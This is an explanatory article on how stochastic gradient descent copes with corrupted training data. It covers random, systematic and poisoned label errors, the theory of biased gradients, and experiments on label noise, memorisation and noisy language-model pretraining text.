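# How far stochastic gradient descent tolerates corrupted training data

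## How SGD combines training examples, and what averaging can and cannot remove

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training neural networks, the models behind current language and image systems. It adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps, each based on a few training examples picked at random. Large training sets contain mistakes. Annotators mislabel photographs, web pages repeat falsehoods, people rating a chatbot's answers sometimes prefer a wrong one, and occasionally someone plants bad data on purpose. SGD has a reputation for tolerating such mistakes because it averages over several examples at each step and over many steps, but how well it tolerates them depends largely on what kind of mistakes they are.

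*Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (Weissmann, 2026) traces SGD to a method that the statisticians Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro developed in the early 1950s. They wanted to find the point at which an unknown function takes a given value, when every measurement of the function contains random error. Their method was to take a small step after each measurement. A condition on the step sizes that soon followed shows why this works. The steps must add up to infinity, so that the process can reach any point, while their squares must have a finite sum, so that the effect of the measurement errors dies away.

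### Loss, gradient and update

A training example pairs an input with a desired output, such as a photograph with the word "cat", or a stretch of text with the word that comes next. The loss is a number that measures how far the model's output is from the desired one. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016), a widely used survey, distinguishes two averages of the loss. The expected risk is the average over all input–output pairs that could occur, weighted by how often each occurs. Developers want to make this small, but nobody can compute it, so training instead reduces the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the training set.

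The gradient is the direction and size of the parameter change that would raise the loss fastest, and training steps the opposite way. An exact gradient requires a pass through the whole training set for a single step. SGD makes do with an estimate from a mini-batch, a handful of randomly chosen examples. Write θ for the parameters, B for the number of examples in the mini-batch, g₁, g₂ and so on for their individual gradients, and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step. The update is then

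θ(new) = θ(old) − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) / B

To illustrate the formula, suppose a model has a single parameter θ, which estimates a fixed quantity, and the training examples are readings y of that quantity. With the loss ½(θ − y)², the gradient for one reading is θ − y. If θ is 8 and the mini-batch holds the readings 12, 9, 15 and 4, the gradients are −4, −1, −7 and +4, and their average is −2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate moves from 8 to 8.2. The reading of 4 alone would have lowered the estimate, but the other three outweighed it. Repeated steps move θ towards the mean of the readings.

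Mini-batch size is a compromise between computation and noise. A step based on one example takes little computation, but its direction is mostly noise, as *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) explains. A step based on all the examples is classic gradient descent, which takes the most computation per step. In practice, programmers shuffle the data, split it into batches, work through them in order, then shuffle again. Popular variants such as Adam rescale the step separately for each parameter, but they also start from the mini-batch average.

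### What the average aims at when some data are wrong

SGD works despite its noisy steps because the noise averages to zero. Weissmann states that the gradient of a randomly drawn example is an unbiased estimate of the full gradient, which means that its average over all possible draws equals the full gradient. When the examples come from a fixed training set, the full gradient is the gradient of the loss on that set. "Unbiased" here describes how the examples are drawn, so the estimate remains unbiased even if half the labels are false.

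Statisticians have a simple way to write down a data source with errors in it, the contamination model of Peter Huber. *On the Benefits of Accelerated Optimization in Robust and Private Estimation* (2025) states it as P = (1 − ε)F + εQ. Here F is the source of clean examples, Q is an arbitrary source of corrupted ones, ε is the corrupted share, and P is the mixture that the learner actually sees. Since the average over a mixture is the mixture of the averages, it follows that

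expected gradient = (1 − ε) × clean gradient + ε × corrupted gradient

where each gradient on the right is the average over its own kind of example. For wrong labels in particular, Bae, Song and Jeong (2024), in *Stochastic Resetting Mitigates Latent Gradient Bias of SGD from Label Noise*, make the same split. They call the second term the latent gradient bias and describe it as a pull towards a false optimum.

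Training settles where the two terms balance, which is the best fit to the mixture, wrong examples included. The update rule does not distinguish wrong examples from unusual ones. How far this point is from the right one depends on the corrupted gradients as well as on ε. If the corrupted gradients cancel, the second term vanishes and leaves (1 − ε) times the clean gradient, which has the right direction and is only slightly shorter. If they point in similar directions, the second term consistently pushes the parameters that way. Even when ε is small, the second term can be large if the corrupted gradients are very large.

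More data from the same source does not change the balance. The Hoeffding inequality, a standard result given in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, bounds the gap between a classifier's error rate on a sample and its expected error rate on the source of that sample. For a classifier fixed in advance and 10,000 independent examples, the gap is within about 1.4 percentage points with 95 per cent probability, and it shrinks as the sample grows. The bound is looser for a classifier trained on the same examples. If the source is the mixture P, a larger sample brings the measured error rate closer to the error rate on P, which counts agreement with a false label as correct.

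### Variance and bias

Statisticians split the error of an estimate into two parts, variance and bias. Variance measures how much the estimate would change from one random sample of data to another. Bias is the difference between the average of those estimates and the true value.

Suppose the true value is 10 and each reading has a random error with standard deviation 5, as likely to be high as low. The typical error of the average is 5 divided by the square root of the number of readings, so 0.5 after 100 readings and 0.05 after 10,000. Now suppose a fifth of the readings are also shifted up by 5. The clean readings average 10 and the corrupted ones average 15, so as the number of readings grows, the overall average approaches 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 11 instead of 10.

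| Number of readings | Typical distance from 10, random errors only | Typical distance from 10, a fifth also 5 too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 1.0 |

With a single reading, the two cases are nearly indistinguishable because the scatter hides the bias. With 10,000 readings, the scatter has almost gone, and the average is precise but still off by the bias. The square-root rule depends on the number of readings, not the number of training steps. A learner that goes through the same 100 readings a thousand times arrives at the mean of those 100 readings, including any error they share.

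A real example comes from *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, in which Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues examined two large surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in the first half of 2021. One of them, run by Delphi and Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week. A random sample of that size would typically miss by a tenth of a percentage point. According to Harvard (2021), the survey put uptake at 70 per cent by the end of May, when the official figure was 53 per cent. The respondents differed from the population in a way that surveying more people of the same sort could not correct.

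For SGD itself, Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, proved the corresponding theorem. They write each gradient estimate as the true gradient plus a bias plus a noise term that averages to zero. As a measure of how far training is from a resting point of the true loss, they take the squared length of the true gradient, averaged over the run. After T steps of size γ, and for a bias of bounded size, this measure is at most

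2F/(Tγ) + γLσ² + ζ²

F is the excess loss at the start, L describes how sharply the loss surface curves, σ² is the variance of the noise and ζ² is the largest squared length of the bias. Longer training shrinks the first term, and smaller steps shrink the second but require more steps. Neither reduces the ζ² term. Ajalloeian and Stich give an example in which training converges to a point whose excess loss exactly equals that term, so a better proof could not remove it in general. In *Learning Deep Neural Networks under Agnostic Corrupted Supervision*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2021) extend the result to wrong labels, which cause the bias in that setting, and conclude that past a certain number of iterations, more iterations do not improve their accuracy guarantee.

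The theorem has an exception when the bias is always a fixed fraction of the true gradient and smaller than it. The bias then shrinks as the model nears the optimum, so SGD still reaches the optimum, but more slowly. Corrupted gradients that cancel among themselves are an example, because they only scale the clean gradient by 1 − ε. Other biases can prevent SGD from converging at all. On a loss that rises indefinitely with slope 1, a constant bias of −2 turns every gradient from +1 into −1, so each step moves the parameter away from the minimum and it never settles.

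Reducing the limiting error requires some knowledge of how the data was corrupted. *Increasing Missingness to Reduce Bias* (2026) analyzes SGD on data whose missing values the analyst has filled in with guesses. The influence of the starting point shrinks in proportion to the number of examples, but the systematic error from the guesses leaves an error of order p² however many examples are used, where p measures how much data is missing. The paper reduces this error to order p⁴ with a correction that uses how the bias depends on the amount missing.

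### Three kinds of corruption

A corrupted example is any training example whose input, label or reward is wrong, whatever the cause. The cause matters because it determines how the corrupted gradients combine when SGD adds them up.

Random errors are those that nobody could predict from the input. A tired annotator who hits a neighbouring key might label one cat a truck and the next a frog, and the gradients from these two errors point in different directions.

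Consistent errors, also called systematic errors or bias in the data, follow a pattern that a model can learn from the input. The simplest pattern is a bias in one direction, like the readings that are 5 too high. More often the bias depends on the input. Suppose annotators label every cat photographed at night as a dog, and such photographs make up one per cent of the training set. The corrupted share is then one per cent overall but a hundred per cent among cats at night. A model with enough parameters can learn different answers for different kinds of input, so correct labels on cats photographed by day do little to offset the wrong ones. Averaging helps only when correct and incorrect examples affect the same prediction.

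Statistical theory has a similar limit. In *Online Robust Regression via SGD on the ℓ1 loss*, Pesme and Flammarion (2020) study how to fit a straight-line relation when an adversary may add errors of any size to some of the outputs. They assume that the errors are independent of the data, because no other assumption of this type would allow the estimate to approach the true relation as the amount of data grows.

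Poisoned examples are ones that someone has made or chosen in order to change what the model learns. Because the definition rests on intent, a poisoned example may look like an accidental error or may form part of a pattern. Liu and colleagues allow their adversary to know the data and the training algorithm, and to replace the labels of a share ε of the examples with any valid values. Such an adversary can look for the most damaging corruption of that size, whereas accidental corruption is a sample of the errors that usually occur.

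### The claim in three strengths

The claim that SGD tolerates bad data can mean at least three things, and people conflate them. The weakest version is that random errors average out. In a well-known form of this claim, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) suggested in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* that the gradients from randomly wrong labels "roughly cancel out" within a batch. They explicitly assume that the errors come from a random process, not an adversary. Neither of the main rival views denies the cancellation, but it is still unclear how much data it requires and how the errors affect a model large enough to memorize individual examples.

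Researchers on data poisoning and robust statistics reject the stronger claim that a few bad examples cannot matter because thousands of good ones outvote them. An average, unlike a vote, gives extreme values more influence. For example, one reading of 1,000,010 among 10,000 readings of about 10 moves the mean by 100. This objection does not refute the first claim, since an example that someone has chosen for its effect is not a random error.

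The strongest version of the argument concludes that a model with enough data ends up with correct answers, or with the values its developers meant to teach. The main objection is that a model learns consistent errors as if they were true. The conclusion would follow if all errors were random, but the readings that settle at 11 show how it fails when they are not. In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the optimist asks why biased human ratings should cause more than a small loss of performance, given how well networks cope with wrong labels. A reply in the discussion under the dialogue quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who holds that human raters make regular, predictable errors. If he is right, a model that fits the ratings perfectly has learned the raters' mistakes along with their preferences.

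## The case that random errors cancel out

The best-known evidence that random errors average out comes from image classification. Rolnick and colleagues trained networks on data in which random labels outnumbered correct ones by up to a hundred to one, and the networks still classified most new images correctly. According to later theory, this is possible because a classifier only has to pick the most common label for each kind of input, and random errors are spread over many wrong labels. The theory also identifies conditions under which errors don't cancel out, including one in which they are perfectly random.

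### Training on mostly random labels

Earlier studies of label noise had replaced correct labels with wrong ones, so more noise also meant fewer correct examples. Rolnick and colleagues instead kept every correctly labelled image and added α copies of it, each with a label drawn at random from all the classes. At a noise ratio of α = 100, the training set therefore contained each image once with its correct label and a hundred times with a random one. In a check that started from 2,500 correct labels, they put the random labels on new images and got essentially the same results.

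They used three standard datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). The table gives the best network's accuracy on correctly labelled test images, at the highest noise ratio they tried on each.

| Collection | Random labels per certain one (α) | Share of labels that are correct | Correct label compared with any one wrong label | Test accuracy |
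|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 10.9% | 1.1 times as common | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18.2% | 2 times as common | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 16.8% | 201 times as common | 70% (top-5) |

Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's five best guesses. The share of correct labels is higher than the noise ratio suggests because some random labels are correct by chance. On ImageNet the random labels are spread over a thousand classes, so the correct label is still far more common than any single wrong label. MNIST is the hardest test of the three, with 11 correct labels for every 10 of each wrong digit.

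A lead of 11 to 10 is too small to identify the digit in a single picture reliably. Each count varies by about 3 by chance, so the labels on one picture of a four will often favour some other digit. But MNIST has roughly 6,000 training pictures of each digit. Over all the fours, "4" appears about 66,000 times and each wrong digit about 60,000 times, and each count varies by only about 230. To benefit from this, the network must treat different pictures of a four as similar, so that their labels count towards the same answer.

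Larger networks coped better. At α = 100 on MNIST, a perceptron, the simplest kind of network, reached only 40 per cent accuracy, against 91 per cent for a four-layer convolutional network, which is designed for images. Rolnick and colleagues trained all the models with AdaDelta, a variant of SGD similar to Adam, and picked the best of four learning rates for each noise level. Their results are therefore evidence about well-tuned training with that variant. For a given amount of data, networks trained on clean labels always did better than those trained on noisy ones.

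In a second experiment on MNIST, with 20 noisy labels per clean one, Rolnick and colleagues made some wrong digits more common than others. They increased the imbalance in steps until the most common wrong digit appeared as often as the right one. In one version, the more common wrong digits were those that networks easily confuse with the right one. In another, they were those that networks rarely confuse with it, and in a third, the order was random. In all three, accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one. However, the errors depended only on the correct digit, not on the individual picture.

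### How many correct labels it takes

The tolerance depends on having enough data. Rolnick and colleagues found a critical number of clean labels, below which training fails and above which more data adds little. To reach 90 per cent accuracy on MNIST, their network needed about 2,000 clean labels at α = 10 and about 10,000 at α = 50. The number needed grew slightly faster than α.

Learning theory predicts nearly this growth, at least for a simpler problem with two classes. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, surveys results that go back to work by Angluin and Laird in 1988. Suppose that each label is wrong with the same probability w, and that a classifier has error rate e on correct labels. It disagrees with a noisy label if it errs and the label is right, or if it is right and the label is wrong. Its measured error is therefore

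(1 − w) × e + w × (1 − e) = w + (1 − 2w) × e

As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, a better classifier still has a lower measured error. With 40 per cent of labels wrong, a classifier with a true error of 5 per cent disagrees with 41 per cent of the labels, and one with a true error of 15 per cent disagrees with 43 per cent. The ranking is unchanged, but the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to two.

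A smaller gap between the shares of right and wrong labels takes more data to detect. If a fraction w of the labels is wrong, the number of examples that is enough to find a good classifier grows as 1/(1 − 2w)², which is a factor of 25 at 40 per cent wrong labels and 2,500 at 49 per cent. In a two-class training set diluted with α random labels per clean one, half of the random labels are right by chance, so 1 − 2w is 1/(1 + α). The total number of examples then grows as (1 + α)², and because one in 1 + α is clean, the number of clean examples grows as 1 + α. Going from α = 10 to α = 50 should multiply the number of clean examples by about 4.6, and the MNIST figures give a factor of 5. The match is encouraging but proves little, because the formula is an upper bound for a learner that picks the best classifier from a finite list, and a convolutional network does not learn that way.

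### What random labels do to the gradient

To support their idea that the errors cancel within a mini-batch, Rolnick and colleagues trained a two-layer network with mini-batches of 32 to 256 examples and found that larger mini-batches made the network more robust to noise. They also found that noisier data needed lower learning rates, as smaller mini-batches do, and concluded that noise reduces the "effective batch size".

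They then considered an infinite batch, in which every possible random label appears in exactly its expected proportion. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label in the data. Of every 1 + α labels, one is certainly correct and α are spread evenly over the K classes. Writing p(k) for the model's probability for class k, the average loss is

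−[1/(1 + α)] × log p(right) − [α/(1 + α)] × (1/K) × [log p(1) + … + log p(K)]

The first part is lowest when the model is certain of the right class, and the second when it gives all classes the same probability. A network trained directly on this formula, with no random labels in its data, lost no accuracy as α increased. Rolnick and colleagues' explanation was that, for large batches, more noise shrinks the true gradient without changing its direction.

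That is accurate at only one point. A network produces a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities, and for cross-entropy the gradient with respect to the scores is the predicted probabilities minus the target ones. Let p be the list of predictions, y the list with 1 for the right class and 0 elsewhere, and u the list with 1/K for every class. The gradient for the infinite batch is

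[1/(1 + α)] × (p − y) + [α/(1 + α)] × (p − u)

The first part is the clean gradient, reduced by a factor of 1 + α. The second is the average gradient of the random labels, which is zero only if p = u, meaning that the model gives every class the same probability. An untrained network is usually close to that state, so the remark describes the start of training fairly well. Once the model gives the right class a higher probability, the random labels pull its predictions back towards equal probabilities, more strongly as its confidence grows. Eventually the two parts balance, and learning stops with the probability of the right class still well below 1.

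The network trained on the formula kept its accuracy because this pull affects all the wrong classes equally and leaves the right class ranked highest. The experiment is weaker evidence about batch size. An infinite batch in this sense contains unlimited fresh random labels for every image, whereas a real training set contains a fixed number. Averaging over the whole training set at every step would still use those same labels. The formula also contains no individual wrong labels for a network to memorize.

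### Accuracy survives and confidence does not

Suppose a set of nearly identical pictures of a four has 10 correct labels and 200 labels chosen at random from the ten digits. The random labels include about 20 of each digit, so "4" appears about 30 times and every other digit about 20 times. A classifier that picks the most common label is right, even though about 180 of the 210 labels are wrong.

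Training with cross-entropy makes the predicted probabilities match the frequencies of the labels, so the best-fitting probability for "4" is 30/210, or about 14 per cent. Each wrong digit gets about 9.5 per cent. If the model gave "4" a probability of 50 per cent, training on clean data would raise it, while training on these data would lower it towards 14 per cent. At the noise ratio of 100 that Rolnick and colleagues reached on MNIST, the best-fitting probability for the correct digit is below 11 per cent.

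The model's answer is then reliable, but its confidence does not measure how reliable. A hospital that had a doctor review every case with less than 90 per cent confidence would have to review them all. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) proposes a training method whose ideal solution is fully confident in the true labels, and notes that this is not true of standard training on noisy labels.

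Someone who knows the noise rate can correct for it. In the example, the random labels add 20/210 to the predicted probability of every digit, and the labels that are always correct add another 10/210 to the right digit. Subtracting 20/210 from the prediction for "4" leaves 10/210, and dividing by 10/210 restores a probability of 1. The noise rate has to come from outside knowledge, because the same 30-to-20 split would also arise from correct labels on scrawls that people read in ten different ways.

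### The threshold for symmetric errors

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved a general version of this result. Noise is symmetric if every label has the same probability w of being wrong and all the wrong classes are equally likely to replace the right one. If p(k) is the probability of class k under correct labels, its probability under noisy ones is

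q(k) = w/(K − 1) + [1 − wK/(K − 1)] × p(k)

The factor in front of p(k) is positive when w is below (K − 1)/K. The classes then keep the same order of probability, so the most probable class does not change. This threshold is 50 per cent wrong labels for two classes and 90 per cent for ten. At the threshold the factor is zero and the labels carry no information, and above it the right label is rarer than any wrong one.

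The formula also explains why Rolnick and colleagues could add so much noise. Uniformly random labels are correct by chance one time in K, so the share of wrong labels in a diluted set is (K − 1)/K times α/(1 + α), which is below the threshold for any α. At α = 100, 89.1 per cent of the labels in their MNIST data were wrong, just below the threshold of 90 per cent.

By the theorem, a network trained on such data approaches the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve, without special treatment of the noise. The theorem rests on two strong assumptions: the amount of data must grow without limit, and the network's probabilities must converge to the true frequencies of the noisy labels, a property called consistency. Mathematicians have proved consistency for certain networks, including some with more parameters than training examples, though the proofs for those require a suitable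 starting point, step size and number of steps. Practical training runs have no such guarantee. Priebe and colleagues did not enforce consistency in their experiments, yet the accuracy of their convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 fell very slowly until the noise neared 90 per cent. An earlier proof, for networks with early stopping, guaranteed robustness only up to a fraction of wrong labels of 1/(4(K − 1)) for K classes, which is less than 3 per cent for ten classes.

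### When the right label stays on top

Real errors are rarely symmetric, so theorists next asked how much asymmetry a classifier can tolerate. *Label Noise* (2024) defines a task as immune to label noise if, for every input, the same class is most probable under both noisy and correct labels. It proves two conditions for immunity, which make different assumptions about the task.

When every input has one definite answer, training is immune to label errors exactly when the right label remains the most common one for every input. The overall error rate and the pattern of errors matter only if they break this condition. Rolnick and colleagues had found the same rule by experiment, but without the requirement that it hold for each input separately.

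Many inputs have no single definite answer. Suppose a blurred photograph has a 51 per cent chance of showing a cat and a 49 per cent chance of showing a dog, and annotators mislabel a tenth of the cats as dogs but make no other mistakes. "Dog" becomes the more common label, at about 54 per cent. To be safe for every possible task, errors must be spread evenly over the wrong classes and leave the right class more likely than each of them. The error rate may still vary from input to input.

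Priebe and colleagues give a formula for how much unequal label errors raise the lowest achievable error rate when there are two classes. If labels of one class are wrong with probability a and those of the other with probability b, both below one half, that rate is multiplied by 1 + 2|a − b|/(1 − 2 × max(a, b)). With probabilities of 40 and 10 per cent, the factor is 4, so an unavoidable error of 2 per cent would become 8 per cent. A task with definite answers has no unavoidable error, so its lowest achievable error rate would stay at zero.

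*Label Noise* also reports a test on real mistakes, using CIFAR-10N, which consists of the CIFAR-10 photographs with labels from human annotators. In its worst version, 40 per cent of the labels are wrong. The test used DINOv2, an image model trained without any labels, to turn each photograph into a list of features, and fitted a simple linear classifier to the human labels. The classifier was 95.7 per cent accurate, compared with 98.7 per cent on a version that combines several annotators' labels. The paper estimates that the errors had changed the most likely label for at most 4 per cent of the photographs. Ordinary human mistakes can therefore come close to satisfying the condition even though they are not symmetric. A network that also learned its features from the noisy labels did worse as the noise increased, for a reason related to memorization.

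### Errors that concentrate

The amount of noise needed to overturn the right label depends on how widely the errors spread. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) work this out for errors that depend on the class in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*. If a fraction w of a class's labels are wrong and are divided equally among s other classes, each of those classes receives a share w/s, and the right label keeps its lead as long as w is below s/(s + 1). With ten classes, errors spread equally over the other nine are therefore harmless below 90 per cent, while errors that always turn a four into a nine are harmless only below 50 per cent, however many classes there are.

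Errors can also concentrate on certain inputs, like the cats photographed at night. If 10 per cent of all labels are wrong and all the errors fall on 15 per cent of the inputs, two thirds of the labels on those inputs are wrong. *Label Noise* proves that, in the worst such case, no method that sees only the noisy labels can do better than guess on inputs where the errors have removed the signal.

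Oyen and colleagues tested the effect with artificial data, points on a plane in up to ten overlapping classes with 100 training points each. A small neural network tolerated uniform noise up to the predicted threshold. But its accuracy fell significantly at 10 or 20 per cent noise when the errors were mainly on points far from the boundaries between classes, where the right answer is clearest. Such errors create new boundaries in the middle of a class. This is the worst case, and it probably doesn't often happen by accident, since people tend to mislabel blurred pictures rather than clear ones. Still, it shows that the high thresholds for uniform noise don't necessarily apply to other noise with the same error rate.

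There is good evidence that real label errors depend to some extent on the input. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, reports a statistical test on Clothing1M, a widely used real-world dataset, which rejected the hypothesis that its label errors are independent of the images. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) produces such errors under controlled conditions by degrading the inputs, for example by blurring a photograph or lowering its contrast, and having a pool of classifiers label the result. A dog reduced to a silhouette may then be labelled a cat. Co-Teaching and DivideMix, two popular methods for learning from noisy labels, failed on some of these datasets in ways that they did not when unreliable labellers made mistakes at similar rates. These are specialized methods rather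 than plain SGD, but the finding supports the view that an error rate alone does not determine how harmful the errors are.

Diochnos distinguishes the effect of malicious errors from the effect of concentrated ones. Suppose chance selects each example with the same probability, below one half, and an adversary decides whether to flip each selected label. If some available classifier fits the clean data perfectly, learning from this data is no harder than learning from random flips at the same rate, because correct labels are still the expected majority for every input. An adversary who can also replace inputs can concentrate the errors. If he controls about 1 per cent of the examples, no algorithm can guarantee an error below 1 per cent in the worst case.

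### Random errors that defeat a simple model

All the guarantees so far require a model that can represent the right answer at the right level of confidence. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, showed that learning can fail without such a model. Boosting methods build a classifier as a weighted vote of simpler ones. Many of them choose the weights by minimizing a convex loss, a bowl-shaped function with no false minima where the search could get stuck. They proved that, for every such loss in a broad class and every rate of random label flips between 0 and 50 per cent, there is a small dataset that boosting learns perfectly without noise but gets half wrong with noise.

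Their dataset has four examples, all with the correct label "positive". Each is a point with two coordinates. The classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds the results and outputs "positive" if the total is above zero. One example is at (1, 0), two are at (γ, −γ) and one is at (γ, 5γ), where γ is a small number. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate gets all four right.

Suppose a tenth of the labels flip at random, γ = 0.03, and the loss is the logistic loss, a standard choice for linear classifiers. The ideal score for every example would be about 2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 90 per cent. To reach that score at (0.03, −0.03) with the first coordinate alone, the first weight would have to be about 73. The example at (1, 0) would then also score 73, and its flipped copies would incur a very large loss. The loss is lowest with weights of about 2.6 and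 6.1. With those weights, the example at (1, 0) scores 2.6 and the one at (0.03, 0.15) scores 1.0, but the two at (0.03, −0.03) score −0.1, so the classifier gets them wrong.

More data does not help, because the calculation already uses the exact proportions of flipped labels. Switching to another training procedure that minimizes the same loss, such as SGD, does not help either, because it would approach the same weights. Long and Servedio showed that early stopping and limiting the size of the weights do not prevent the failure in boosting.

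The example does not contradict the theorem of Priebe and colleagues, since a linear classifier with two weights is not consistent. It cannot be equally unsure about all four examples, whereas a more flexible model could score each one 2.2 and classify them all correctly. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) made this argument precise in *What killed the Convex Booster?*. They designed a boosting algorithm that can build several types of model and proved that it fails on these data when restricted to linear classifiers but finds the best possible predictor when it builds decision trees, at any noise rate below one half. They conclude that the limited model causes the failure in this case, not convex losses or boosting.

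Changing the loss is a less certain remedy. Random label flips do not change which linear classifier of a given size minimizes the "unhinged" loss. But in *The perils of being unhinged*, Long and Servedio (2021) constructed clean data on which that classifier is already wrong half the time, so being unaffected by noise does not make it accurate.

### Random text in language models

Language models also learn by classification, since they predict which token, a word or piece of a word, comes next. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested whether these models tolerate random errors too. They trained models the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on web text with sequences of random tokens added. With 5 per cent random tokens, the loss on clean text rose by only 0.2 per cent, and with 20 per cent by about 1 per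 cent. On four text-classification tasks, a simple classifier built on the models' features averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy when the models were trained without noise and 71.3 per cent when they were trained with 20 per cent noise.

Cancellation is probably not the main reason. In their explanation, Ru and colleagues assume that random sequences never look like real text. A model can then make different predictions after gibberish than after a normal sentence, so the random tokens take little probability from the correct ones. Rolnick and colleagues had seen a similar effect with images. When they added randomly labelled pictures of static, accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not fall at any noise level. Random labels on photographs from a related collection reduced accuracy about half as much as random labels on CIFAR-10's own images. A random word in an otherwise normal sentence would be more like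 a mislabelled digit, but the experiment with separate random sequences does not test that case.

The effect of random tokens also depends on the set they are drawn from. Ru and colleagues drew most of theirs from the whole vocabulary. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) found that random tokens from a much smaller set can make training break down.

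## What random errors still cost: memorisation and unstable training

Random errors cancel if every pass through the data brings new ones, but a training set's labels are fixed, and SGD usually goes through them many times. If an annotator has labelled one photograph of a cat as a truck, its gradient pushes towards "truck" on every pass. A network with enough parameters can eventually learn to label this photograph a truck without changing its answer on other cats. Fitting an individual example without learning a rule that covers it is called memorisation, and it accounts for a large part of the harm random errors do in image classification. Language models often go through their training text only once, so they have less opportunity to memorise errors, but random text can make their training break down.

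### Networks can fit meaningless labels

A large network can in principle fit any set of labels, and *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that SGD can find such a fit on natural images. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and left the images and training settings unchanged. A small version of Inception, a convolutional network, reached 100 per cent accuracy on the 50,000 training images but 9.8 per cent on test images, which is chance level for ten classes. On ImageNet, with about 1.3 million training images, a larger version fitted 95 per cent of the random labels.

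These labels had no connection with the images, so the network must have memorized them. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues also proved that memorization takes surprisingly few parameters. A two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any desired outputs on n examples with d input values each. That comes to about 102,000 weights for their CIFAR-10 images, which had 2,352 input values each after cropping. The small Inception network had 16 times as many.

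Standard methods against overfitting made little difference. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay keeps the parameters small. With both in use, the ImageNet network still fitted 91 per cent of its random labels. However, a different network, AlexNet, failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 when trained with weight decay.

When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. They had evidently learned what the correct labels had in common and memorised the rest. A network can therefore fit every training example and still predict well. With correct labels, the same Inception network also fitted its training set perfectly and got up to 89 per cent of test images right. Theorists still discuss why such a fit does so little harm, for example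 in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026).

### Patterns before exceptions

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found that networks learn general patterns before they memorise wrong labels. They trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with between 20 and 80 per cent of the labels randomised. Accuracy on held-out images peaked while the networks' predictions still differed from many training labels, then fell as the networks fitted those labels.

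They also measured how complicated the networks' answers had become. For each held-out image, they searched for an altered copy that looked the same to a person but got a different answer from the network. The share of images with such a copy rose greatly as the network moved from fitting real patterns to fitting noise. We would expect this if memorizing means making many small exceptions to a simple rule.

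In another test, they trained a network on real data for a single pass from each of 100 random starting points. The networks classified many images correctly in nearly every run and others incorrectly in nearly every run, so they were learning the same patterns first. When the images were pure noise, how often each one was classified correctly varied no more than it would by chance.

### Why the wrong labels take over

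The order follows from how the gradients add up. In a set of 100 similar photographs of cats, 60 might be labelled "cat" and 40 might have wrong labels spread evenly over nine other classes. With cross-entropy loss, each photograph pushes the score of each class by the difference between the target probability and the predicted probability.

1. An untrained network gives every class a probability of about 10 per cent. Each correct label pushes the "cat" score up by 0.9, and each wrong label pushes it down by 0.1, so the net push is 54 − 4 = 50 upwards. The wrong labels also push up the scores of other classes, but only four or five photographs support each of these. The network therefore learns to answer "cat" for all 100 photographs, including the mislabelled ones.

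2. As the probability of "cat" rises, the correctly labelled photographs push less and the others push back harder. At 60 per cent the two sides are equal, at 60 × 0.4 = 24 and 40 × 0.6 = 24. A model that cannot tell the photographs apart stops here.

3. A large network can tell them apart, for example by a detail in the background. Changes that affect one photograph at a time can still lower the loss. Each correctly labelled photograph pushes the score of its own label up by 0.4, and each mislabelled one by about 0.96. The 40 wrong labels now exert a larger total push than the 60 correct ones, and they drive the updates until the network has memorized them.

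*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) proved that the same sequence occurs even in a linear classifier. The data form two round clouds of points in p dimensions, one for each class, with their centres a fixed distance apart. A share Δ of the n labels is random, so about half that share is wrong. The theorem applies as n and p grow together, with p between (1 − Δ/2) × n and n, and requires the random variation in each dimension to be small. If 40 per cent of the labels are random, p must be between 80 and 100 per cent of n.

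Under these conditions, gradient descent almost certainly first moves towards the correct boundary between the clouds. The classifier's accuracy on the mislabelled training points, measured against their true labels, rises from about 50 per cent to more than 99.99 per cent. Meanwhile, the gradients of correctly labelled points shrink and those of mislabelled points grow. If training continues indefinitely, the classifier memorises every wrong label.

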